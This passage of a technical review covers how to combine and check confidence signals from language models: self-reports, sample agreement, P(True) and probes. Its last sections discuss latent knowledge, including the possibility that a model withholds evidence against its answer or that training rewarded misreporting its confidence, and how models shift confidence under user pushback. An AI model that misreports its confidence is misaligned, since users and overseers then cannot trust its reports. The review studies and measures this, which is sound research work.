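The baseline needs the same recalibration as the combined estimate. Terven and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to judge answers, and it had a Brier score of 0.154 on trivia, compared with 0.314 for the original model's P(True). But recalibration alone lowered P(True)'s score to 0.189, so about four fifths of the apparent gain was possible without a new signal.

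Output length should be a second baseline, because measuring it requires no extra work. In Althoubi's study, length alone had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 on MATH-500, probably because harder problems lead to longer solutions. Other signals can be predictive mainly because they track length. A count of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B, but only 0.474 after Althoubi removed the effect of length. A fair test compares the combined estimate with length and agreement used together.

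### Comparing the scores on untouched questions

The main result is the difference in Brier score between the combination and the baseline. Murphy's decomposition shows whether that difference comes from resolution or calibration. An interval for the difference comes from resampling the test questions with replacement, keeping all the answers to each question together. Each resample contains as many questions as the test set and gives one difference between the two Brier scores. The middle 95% of the differences from several thousand resamples forms the interval.

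Drawing whole questions matters because ten answers to one question contain less information than answers to ten different questions. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, ten answers whose marks have a correlation of 0.5 contain about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, so 2,000 answers to 200 questions are equivalent to about 360 independent answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for clusters of related answers, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters for the same reason. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual formulas for confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points, and a confidence test with 300 answers may contain only 30 errors.

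### The guessing ceiling

AUROCs from multiple-choice and open-ended questions are not directly comparable, because a lucky guess can look exactly like an unlucky one. Althoubi derives a ceiling for a model that knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If a guess is right with probability c, the model's accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, so

K = (a − c) / (1 − c).

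At best, a confidence score ranks every known answer above every wrong one, while lucky guesses do no better than chance against wrong ones. This gives

ceiling = K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a.

On the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, sample agreement had an AUROC of 0.605 for Gemma-3 12B, whose accuracy was 38.6%. If the model answers each question either reliably or by guessing at random, that accuracy implies about 18 reliable answers and 82 guesses per 100 questions, with about 20 or 21 of the guesses correct. Lucky guesses then make up 53% of its correct answers. Because a confidence signal can't separate lucky guesses from wrong ones, the highest AUROC it could reach is 0.47 + (0.53 × 0.5), or 0.735. Agreement therefore achieved 45% of the possible improvement over chance, rather than the 21% that a ceiling of 1 would imply.

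The ceiling matters less when accuracy is high and there are more options. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, the ceiling was 0.992. It holds only if the model never does worse than guessing. If a misconception leads the model to choose one wrong option, its chance of being right may be close to zero, and a probe that recognises such questions could exceed the ceiling.

### From a probability to a decision

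Suppose that showing a correct answer costs nothing, showing a wrong one costs E, and abstaining costs A. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected cost of (1 − p)E if the system shows it. This is lower than A when

p > 1 − A/E.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970. If abstaining means paying a person $1 to check the answer, and an error costs $10, the threshold is 0.9.

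With this threshold, whether the system shows the answer with channel scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 depends on the pooling formula. The system shows the answer if it multiplies the odds, which gives 0.93. It abstains if it averages the probabilities (0.73), averages the log-odds (0.76) or extremizes with γ = 2 (0.87). Extremizing would need a γ above about 2.4 to bring the estimate past 0.9.

Wrongly showing the answer costs more than wrongly abstaining. If the true probability is 0.93, showing the answer costs $0.70 on average, so abstaining wastes $0.30. If it is 0.76, showing the answer costs $2.40 on average, $1.40 more than abstaining. The cautious formula is therefore safer when the overlap between the channels is unknown and errors are costly.

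Costs can also differ between questions. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, had language models compare questions in groups of four and pick those where a failure would do the most and the least harm. They turned these choices into a cost L for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L, and refusing an answerable question loses C. The system should answer when

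p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

This is the same rule as before, with both losses measured from the value of a correct answer, so that E = 1 + L and A = 1 + C. With C = 2, which Lei and colleagues mainly used, the threshold is 0.5 when an error loses 5 points and 0.9 when it loses 29. A single threshold would be wrong for at least one of these penalties, even with perfect probabilities.

Software outside the model should apply the threshold, because changing a threshold stated in the prompt may barely affect how often the model abstains. Moon tested thresholds stated in the prompt on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it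 should have increased it.

### Repeating the test on new data and new models

Terven and colleagues tested decisions about whether to answer as well as the scores themselves. At threshold t, a correct answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong one lost t, and abstaining earned nothing, so answering gains points on average when the probability p of being correct is above t. They recalibrated both scores on TriviaQA and applied them unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The points are averages per question over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

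| Dataset | Measure | P(True) | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | AUROC | 0.779 | 0.852 |
| TriviaQA | Brier | 0.189 | 0.154 |
| TriviaQA | Points | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open | AUROC | 0.648 | 0.787 |
| NQ-Open | Brier | 0.237 | 0.172 |
| NQ-Open | Points | −0.031 | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than P(True) did (30.9% against 20.2%) and made fewer errors among them (14.5% against 23.0%). The 99% interval for its gain in points ran from 0.010 to 0.026. On NQ-Open, it again beat P(True) on all three measures, but it scored below zero, so always abstaining would have been better. At the 0.65 threshold, 45.7% of the answers it released were wrong, although the rule allows at most 35%. The selector was overconfident on the new questions, and comparing only AUROC or Brier scores would not have shown that this made it worse than always abstaining.

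Strict grading explains part of this. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that exact matching had marked wrong. With those corrections, the selector's result on NQ-Open rose to −0.004 (interval −0.015 to 0.006), so it may be about as good as always abstaining. Moon also found that a threshold can fail on new data. With P(True) recalibrated on TriviaQA and a threshold of 0.75, the system scored worse on PopQA than the models did when they chose whether to answer under the "I abstain" instruction.

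The same test is needed after a model update, because the new version may give different answers and scores. Someone has to grade the new answers, since the old grades don't apply to them. Recording the exact version also helps. Ding could not recover which versions of GPT-4.1 the students had used, and reran part of the study on a version that was recorded. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. If an update had the same effect, an agreement of 0.8 would be weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it was before.

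### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how risk, the share of a system's answers that are wrong, changes with coverage, the share of questions it answers. Sorting the answers from most to least confident and adding them one at a time produces the curve. The table does this for five invented answers.

| Answer added | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 20% | 0% |
| correct | 40% | 0% |
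| wrong | 60% | 33% |
| correct | 80% | 25% |
| wrong | 100% | 40% |

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines the area under the curve, the usual summary, as the average of the risks at each step. Here the area is 0.197. A perfect ranking would put both errors last, giving an area of 0.13.

Errors near the top of the ranking add the most to this area. With five answers, an error in first place adds 0.457 and an error in last place adds 0.04. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the number of errors among the answers shown by the number of all questions, not just those answered. An error in first place then counts five times as much as one in last place, instead of about eleven times. Neither version accounts for some errors being more serious than others.

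Scores can be compared fairly only if they cover the same questions. Ding compared signals from GPT-4.1 mini on 50 science questions and found areas of 0.44 for agreement, 0.41 for P(True) and 0.30 for self-report. But a program could read the self-report for only 39 of the questions, which Ding notes were a favourable subset. A combination of the three signals had an area of 0.37, but its rank correlation with correctness was 0.30, close to agreement's 0.31. With 50 questions, the intervals are too wide to show whether combining helped.

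The shape of the curve of error rate against coverage can matter more than the area under it. Phillips and colleagues used logistic regression to combine entropy with a probe that read the prompt. When the 8-billion-parameter Ministral answered biomedical questions, using entropy alone did not bring the error rate below 15% unless the system abstained on nearly every question, probably because confident errors had the same low entropy as correct answers. Adding the probe brought the rate below 15% while the system still answered a useful share of the questions. The combination improved most results across four models and three datasets, although adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help on the hardest set of medical questions.

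Phillips and colleagues chose each threshold to meet a target error rate on held-out answers, then checked the actual rate on the test set. This is a good check of calibration where it matters, but a system can meet a target error rate while showing answers that a cost threshold would withhold. Suppose half the answers have a 99% chance of being correct and the other half have an 85% chance. Showing them all gives an error rate of 8%, which meets a 10% target, but at a cost ratio of 1 to 10 the system should withhold all the answers with an 85% chance.

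### Comparing at equal cost

A combined estimate that uses ten samples should beat agreement among ten samples, as well as a single self-report. Matching the number of samples may not equalize compute, because samples vary in length. In Althoubi's study, Qwen3 models averaged 6,324 tokens per answer with reasoning and 1,405 without, so one reasoning answer used as many tokens as four or five ordinary ones. Sampling can also stop early once the answers agree. In Ding's simulation, this took an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate for the majority answer.

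Extra samples are sometimes worth drawing. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to developers. The model's self-reported confidence averaged about 99%. They could not use a probe because the developer interface gives no access to activations. The table shows the AUROCs of the scores they could compute.

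| Score | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging in the reasoning | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Output length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Pandey and colleagues tried a classifier with 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability and stated confidence, but it reached only 0.548 on the model's high-confidence answers. Of the methods they tried, only repeated sampling separated errors from correct answers well on both tasks. When they made the system abstain if five samples disagreed too much, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 43% to 83%, while coverage fell to 28%.

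Whether that is an improvement depends on the costs. The test had 103 questions, and the table below gives the counts behind the percentages. Its last two columns assume that abstaining costs $1.

| Policy | Errors shown | Questions withheld | Total cost, $10 per error | Total cost, $5 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 59 | 0 | $590 | $295 |
| Abstain on disagreement | 5 | 74 | $124 | $99 |
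| Always abstain | 0 | 103 | $103 | $103 |

At $10 per error, the filter is far better than answering everything but worse than never answering, because 83% is below the 90% threshold. The 83% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, because only 29 answers were shown. A stricter cut-off might do better.

### Weighted voting

Confidence scores can also be used to choose among several sampled answers, by giving confident answers more weight in the vote. Althoubi tested this with eight samples per question, comparing seven methods with plain majority voting across eight model settings and five benchmarks. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

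Weighted and plain voting agreed in 98.5% of 65,576 cases. When they disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in all the other disagreements, weighting raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. The effect is small because confidence rarely varies enough between answers to one question to change the winner. For example, if six samples give 12 and two give 15, then for 15 to win, its samples need more than three times the weight, on average, of those that gave 12.

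A confidence score that can't improve a vote could still be useful for abstaining, because a vote compares answers to the same question, while abstaining depends on comparing answers to different questions. Suppose all eight samples agree on each of two questions, but a probe gives one answer 0.95 and the other 0.5. No weights can change either vote, but a system with a threshold of 0.9 would show the first answer and withhold the second. Xia and colleagues simulated one such score, which tracks only the difficulty of the question.

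### Routing questions to another model

A system can pass uncertain questions to a more expensive model instead of abstaining. Ding simulated this on GPQA Diamond with three models from the GPT-4.1 family, passing a question on when agreement was low.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the smallest model (GPT-4.1 nano) | 30% |
| Always GPT-4.1 | 33% |
| Random routing, at best | 34% |
| Routing by agreement, at best | 36% |
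| Always GPT-4.1 mini | 40% |
| Perfect routing | 44% |

Agreement was slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to pass on, but the largest model was no better at answering them. Always using GPT-4.1 mini, which requires no confidence score, beat the routing system. Even perfect routing would have beaten this by only four percentage points, so a better combined estimate could not have helped much here.

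## Checking whether a disagreement between channels is real

A model may report 95% confidence in an answer that only four of ten samples repeat. The gap may be noise, or it may come from how the two scores were measured. A disagreement is persistent if neither explains it. This means that the recalibrated scores for the same answer still differ in the same direction after rewording, resampling and retraining, and that the gap recurs on new questions of the same kind.

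### Scoring the same answer on the same scale

Many gaps arise because the channels score different things. A self-report given before the model answers can only estimate its chance of success, while one given afterward can also use the answer itself. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found that the later self-reports were generally better calibrated and better at predicting correctness, especially in mathematics. Comparing an early self-report with a probe at the end of the answer would therefore confuse the effect of timing with a difference between channels.

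A score may also not depend on the answer it rates. You can test for this by giving the channel a second answer with a different meaning and checking whether the score changes. Xia and colleagues measured how much more a score differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On science questions, this averaged 0.21 for a probe at the end of the answer, 0.03 for self-report and 0.00 for a probe on the question alone. The two probes could therefore disagree about a particular answer simply because one of them has only the question as input.

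Missing scores can also produce a gap between channels. When Ding asked GPT-4.1 mini for its confidence on 50 competition mathematics problems, a program could read the self-report for only three of them. Those three self-reports averaged 0.92, although the model got almost none of the 50 problems right.

Once the scores refer to the same answers, each channel needs recalibrating. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that self-reports averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. The gap between the two channels kept its direction in every model under a differently worded prompt. Recalibration would still remove the average gap, because it would move both averages to the model's actual accuracy. Only gaps on particular answers or kinds of question can remain after recalibration.

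The recalibration should use graded answers from the same task. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) measured the average sample agreement behind hedging phrases such as "I think". For GPT-5, these averages predicted the agreement behind new sentences with a mean error of 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. All 13 models had larger errors on other datasets. A conversion from words to probabilities fitted on another dataset could therefore create a sizeable gap between channels by itself.

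### Repeating the measurements

The next check is to measure each channel again and see whether the gap remains. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence with two other wordings, one of which asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A gap of 0.05 under one wording is therefore weak evidence that the channels really disagree.

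Repeating the same prompt is a separate test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends it even at temperature 0, because rounding differences and unannounced model updates can still change the output. The researcher also has to account for caching, since a stored response makes a score look more stable than it is. For sample agreement, the equivalent test is to draw a new set of samples.

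Retraining a probe sometimes changes its results very little. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe on the original model and another on a version fine-tuned to play Charles Darwin. The two probes' scores for 14,400 statements had a rank correlation of 0.99. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested probes on syntax with three training seeds. Accuracy stayed at exactly 0.625 for one Llama model but ranged from 0.479 to 0.625 for a Gemma model. All the published accuracies are multiples of 1/48, so the test probably had 48 items, and the Gemma range would then be a difference of seven items.

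Retraining the probe on different questions is a better test of whether a gap between channels depends on the training set than changing only the random seed. A new seed can be too easy a test because a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so retraining it on the same data gives the same probe.

Averaging over wordings makes sense, but averaging over settings that people would report separately, such as reasoning on and off, can hide a reversal. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives an example from model rankings. On school science questions, Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B with no worked examples in the prompt and 16.6 points ahead with two. The average puts Qwen 6.4 points ahead, which hides Llama's lead when the prompt has no examples. A gap between channels that changes direction when reasoning is switched on should likewise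 count as two results.

Finally, the gap has to recur on new questions. Researchers should specify the kind of question, such as dates in the lives of little-known people, before they look at the new scores. Otherwise they can easily find some description that fits the largest gaps in any dataset.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise makes two channels look less alike than they are. Suppose each score is a stable part plus random noise, and the noise in one channel is unrelated to the noise in the other. The noise then leaves the covariance between the channels unchanged but increases their variances, which lowers the correlation. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the stable part. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed the correction

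corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of channel 1 × reliability of channel 2).

If the observed correlation is 0.30 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.30/√0.4, or 0.47. Two channels with these reliabilities and identical stable parts would have an observed correlation of about 0.63. Noise therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

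To estimate a channel's reliability, measure it twice on the same answers and correlate the results.

| Channel | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Self-report | The request for confidence, in different words |
| Sample agreement | The samples, with a new set each time |
| Probe | The training, on different questions |

The reliability must belong to the score actually in use. If one measurement has reliability ρ, the average of K measurements has reliability

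Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

Ten samples per question can be split into two groups of five, with agreement calculated in each group. If the two agreement scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 2 × 0.5/1.5, or about 0.67, for agreement among all ten samples.

The same numbers show how far a gap is likely to shrink on a second measurement. If two scores have equal spread, the reliability of their difference is

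(average reliability − observed correlation) / (1 − observed correlation).

With the figures above, this is (0.65 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.5. Answers picked for having a gap of 0.4 would average a gap of about 0.2 when measured again. This is another reason to test a gap on fresh measurements rather than the ones used to find it.

The reliabilities should be calculated in the same way as the conditional correlation, within one task and separately for correct and wrong answers. The corrected correlation estimates how closely the channels would agree without noise. The uncorrected conditional correlation is the right one for choosing weights, because the scores being pooled still contain noise.

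The correction can fail badly when a reliability is low. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard an image is for a neural network, with about 500 images in each of 100 classes. The corrected correlation fell outside the range −1 to 1 in 70 classes, and in one class its absolute value reached 24,000. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports a milder failure on one task, where a correction that left out the Spearman–Brown step gave a value above 1 in 42% of resamples.

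Li and Ni propose correcting a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with a true reliability of 0.2, this rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time with 50 cases and 12% of the time with 500. With 500 cases, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Correcting a correlation among wrong answers would therefore require hundreds of wrong answers, which many confidence studies don't have.

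Sometimes the data make any correction impossible. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, treating the 0–100 self-report and the answer-or-pass format as two measurements of the same thing would give a negative reliability, which has no real square root.

Shared noise causes the opposite error. If self-report and agreement come from the same few samples, an unusual set of samples can affect both. In a simulation by Li and Ni, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors of two scores raised the estimated correlation by 0.15. Using separate samples for each channel avoids this.

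### Four combinations of self-report and agreement

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers into four groups, Drift, Entrenched, Confabulation and Knotted, based on how consistent the samples are and how much probability the model assigns to its tokens. The match in the table below is only approximate because token probability is not the same as self-report. However, in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the token-based score that defined the groups was P(True), which is closely related to self-report.

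The table also covers correct answers, since nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. "High" and "low" are relative to the channel's other scores on the same task.

| Self-report | Agreement | Similar DECK error | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Entrenched | The answer is right, or the model repeats a misconception | Consult a document or a model from another family |
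| High | Low | Drift | Self-report is always high, several answers are right, or the program failed to match equivalent answers | Group the answers by meaning again, then ask for confidence in each rival answer |
| Low | High | Knotted | The model repeats a guess, the wording lowers self-report, or the order of options favours one answer | Reword the confidence prompt and shuffle the options |
| Low | Low | Confabulation | The model lacks the fact, or the question is ambiguous | Clarify the question, then look up the answer |

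Agreement can detect Drift and Confabulation, while token probabilities can detect Knotted errors and Confabulation. Neither can detect Entrenched errors. Chauhan recommends an independently trained judge model for those.

Chauhan tested the groups on questions where the cause of an error was partly known. Questions about rarely viewed Wikipedia subjects should produce Confabulation, which was the largest group for all three models, at 38% to 50% of answers. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also had about 30% of their answers in the Entrenched group. Chauhan explains that a model asked for an obscure person's occupation may settle on a common one, such as "politician", and repeat it with confidence.

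Unanswerable questions should produce Entrenched errors, because the model invents an answer and repeats it. About 72% of the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini to these questions fell in the Entrenched group, as did 62% of those from Llama-3-8B. The GPT-4o and Gemini figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the agreement score was zero for every answer from those two models and only token probability separated them.

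These questions also show that agreement between channels doesn't guarantee a correct answer. GPT-4o confidently made up an answer 91% of the time, and the AUROC of its P(True) fell from 0.675 on trivia to 0.331. A probe on Llama's last layer did no better than chance, while one on an earlier layer reached 0.63. Both probe results are uncertain because only 36 of Llama's responses were acceptable.

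The groups depend heavily on the cut-offs. Chauhan chose the cut-offs that best separated right from wrong answers in each dataset. For Llama on trivia, the cut-off for P(True) was 0.996, so an answer with a P(True) of 0.99 counted as "low". When Chauhan set the cut-offs on separate data, the largest group stayed the same in 11 of 12 tests, but the share of answers in a group changed by up to 12 percentage points.

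### A gap created by the cut-off

The audit by Ghosh and colleagues shows how a cut-off can produce an apparent pattern. They compared recalibrated self-report with agreement on 831 questions, using 0.5 to divide high from low. Self-report was low and agreement was high in 90 cases, which they called excessive hedging. The reverse, performative certainty, occurred in nine. At face value, the models understated their confidence ten times as often as they overstated it.

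Most of this imbalance came from the 0.5 cut-off. Recalibration had moved nearly all the self-reports close to a low base rate. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, no self-report exceeded 0.5, so performative certainty was impossible there. Agreement varied more and could still exceed 0.5. All 90 hedging cases came from two of the nine combinations, and all nine certainty cases came from one.

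Ghosh and colleagues then dropped the cut-off and subtracted agreement from self-report. The mean difference was −0.006 and the median −0.0004, so there was no general tendency to hedge. Neither the question's length nor the presence of a year, other digits or several named entities explained the size of the gap. Some features predicted which of the four groups a question fell into when all the tasks were combined, but not within any single model and task, so they probably only indicated which task the question came from.

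Recalibration gives both channels the same average on each task, so the mean gap between them should be near zero even if they disagree on individual answers. The standard deviation of the gap, 0.114, is more informative. Some of this spread must be noise, but the audit doesn't report reliabilities for the two scores. It gives no evidence of a persistent disagreement, but it can't rule one out.

### How the signals separate after a user replies

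*Not One Belief* is better evidence of a real difference because it changed one thing at a time. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 59.5% of them correctly. The user then asked again, agreed, or challenged the answer with a wrong or right alternative. The study tracked self-report, P(True), the average probability of the answer's tokens, and a probe trained on the first answers. The table shows the mean change in each signal after the user's reply.

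| User's reply | Accuracy afterwards | Self-report | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Suggests a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Suggests the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Self-reported confidence fell even when the user's correction raised accuracy by 25 points. Recalibrating each signal after the reply could remove these average changes, but it could not fix a signal that had become worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The next table shows the AUROCs before and after the user suggested a wrong answer.

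| Signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token probability | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Before the challenge, three of the signals ranked answers about equally well. Afterwards, only P(True) still ranked them well, and self-report had overtaken the other two. Weights fitted to first answers would therefore be wrong for answers given under pressure.

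The probe's score seemed to track whether the model kept its answer. After the user asked again, the score rose by 0.38 on answers that were wrong both times, while P(True) rose by only 0.01. The probe's score rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but the probe had been trained on the same questions. On questions left out of its training, the disagreement with P(True) on repeated errors remained in two of the six models, with the probe's score rising by 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B. The rise for Qwen2-7B was too small to distinguish from zero, and the score fell for Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral and Phi-4.

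### Pooling, repairing or withholding

If the corrected correlation is close to 1 and the gaps shrink on remeasurement, the disagreement is mostly noise and the scores should be pooled. Repeating the noisier channel also helps. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging four wordings of a self-report raises its reliability from 0.5 to 0.8.

If regrouping the answers, rewording the prompt or recalibrating removes a gap between channels, the affected channel needs repair before it is combined with the others. In Cacioli's study of small models, self-report varied so little that token probabilities explained less than 1% of its variance. A gap between such a self-report and a probe mainly reflects this lack of variation. It is better to replace the self-report with P(True), or leave it out, than to interpret the gap.

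If the gap persists, answers already marked right or wrong can show how often the model is right when the gap occurs. Suppose 100 answers to questions of one kind have a high self-report and a low probe score, and 60 of them are correct. The estimate for similar answers should then be about 0.60, even if the usual formula gives 0.76. A system that requires 0.9 would withhold these similar answers either way, but one that requires 0.7 would wrongly show them if it relied on the formula. Without marked answers, it is safer to withhold the answer or look for outside evidence. These decisions don't depend on what the gap implies about the model's knowledge.

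Asking the same model again is unlikely to show whether the disagreement is real. *Not One Belief* followed 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when the user asked a second time. Asking more times corrected two of them by the fifth turn, and starting a new chat corrected none. When allowed to abstain, the model withheld 94% of these errors, but also 62% of the answers it had got right both times.

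Across four models, one retrieved sentence fixed 67% to 76% of the repeated errors when it included the correct answer, but only 2% to 12% when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also reduced accuracy on previously correct answers from 100% to between 30% and 78%. In real use, it isn't known which sentences contain the correct answer. When the study used a check that didn't rely on this information, the system repaired only 2% to 12% of errors.

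## What lasting disagreement says about stated and latent knowledge

If a model states 95% confidence in an answer, a probe gives the same answer 0.4, and no check for artefacts explains the gap, the model may contain evidence against its answer that it does not report. This is what people usually mean by latent knowledge. In 2022, Burns and colleagues used no labelled answers to find a direction in a network's activations that separates true from false statements. A year later, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu and colleagues asked why a model's outputs disagree with its internal representations of truthfulness.

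A lasting gap has at least four other explanations, though, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model holds information it does not report | The probe ranks answers better than any score computed from the model's output, and changing the activations along the probe's direction changes what the model does |
| The probe learned something from its labels that the model does not use | Text features or another model's activations predict correctness equally well, and changing the activations has no effect |
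| The self-report measures something else, such as commitment to the answer | The self-report predicts that other thing better than it predicts correctness |
| There is no single belief to report | No one number predicts how the model responds to different questions about the same fact |
| Training rewarded misreporting | The self-report changes with the consequences of the report, while the evidence stays the same |

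Several of these explanations can be true of the same model. A probe may pick up both real information and an artefact, and a self-report may mix an estimate of correctness with something else.

### Gaps of scale

Some gaps don't require any of the five explanations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events from retrieved articles. They compared forecasts from a probe with the probabilities the model stated, using 3,020 of each.

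| | Self-report | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| AUROC | 0.758 | 0.756 |

Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44% of the time. The probe avoids this overconfidence but ranks the forecasts no better than the self-report does. Recalibrating the self-report would probably remove most of the difference, so the two differ mainly in scale. Despite the paper's title, these figures give little reason to think that this model has latent knowledge that its stated probabilities don't reflect.

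The two scores can contain different information even if their AUROCs are equal, because they may rank different forecasts highly. If their conditional correlation were 0.5, the formula for normally distributed scores would give a combined AUROC of 0.79. A test for unreported information should therefore check whether the probe adds anything to the recalibrated self-report.

The gap between probe and self-report remains in a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.783 and the self-report 0.691. After Sarfati and colleagues removed cases where the reasoning had already revealed a probability, the probe's AUROC was still 0.110 higher, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149.

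Much of the probe's success could come from detecting whether the articles contain the answer. The 8B forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when they did, and only 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. A probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Detecting whether the answer is present is useful for estimating confidence, but it does not require hidden knowledge of the future.

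Rescaling also fails if the self-report hardly varies. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) had the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL identify food in damaged photographs. Its average self-reported confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On moderately dark photographs, token probability had an AUROC of 0.92 and the self-report 0.61. This comparison rests on roughly eight errors, since there were about 100 photographs and accuracy was 92%. On the darkest photographs, accuracy fell to 22% and token probability had an AUROC of only 0.62. Both signals largely lacked the information there, so the title's claim holds only for milder damage.

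### Information missing from the output

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give latent knowledge a definition that one can measure. For one question, they take every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and count the share in which a score ranks the correct answer higher:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs.

A model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its activations has a higher average K than every score that uses only its token probabilities. K resembles AUROC but compares only answers to the same question, so a probe can't raise its K just by detecting which questions are easy.

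Their example question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Mark | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | correct | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | correct | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
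| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, even though it gives the best answer a score below one half.

The study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher K than the best score based on token probabilities, which was always P(True). The average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. The study excluded self-reported numbers because they performed poorly in early tests, so the probe's advantage over them is probably larger than its advantage over P(True).

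On 9% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one once the researchers added it to the list. The chance of any one sample being correct on these questions is probably below 0.3%. Sample agreement would give the correct answer a score of zero, so the probe can detect information that sampling misses.

This ability to recognize correct answers is hard to exploit, though. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the sampled answers whenever it was missing would have raised accuracy to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer.

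In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The smallest model answered "yes" every time.

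| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the yes/no margin | 0.887 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 |
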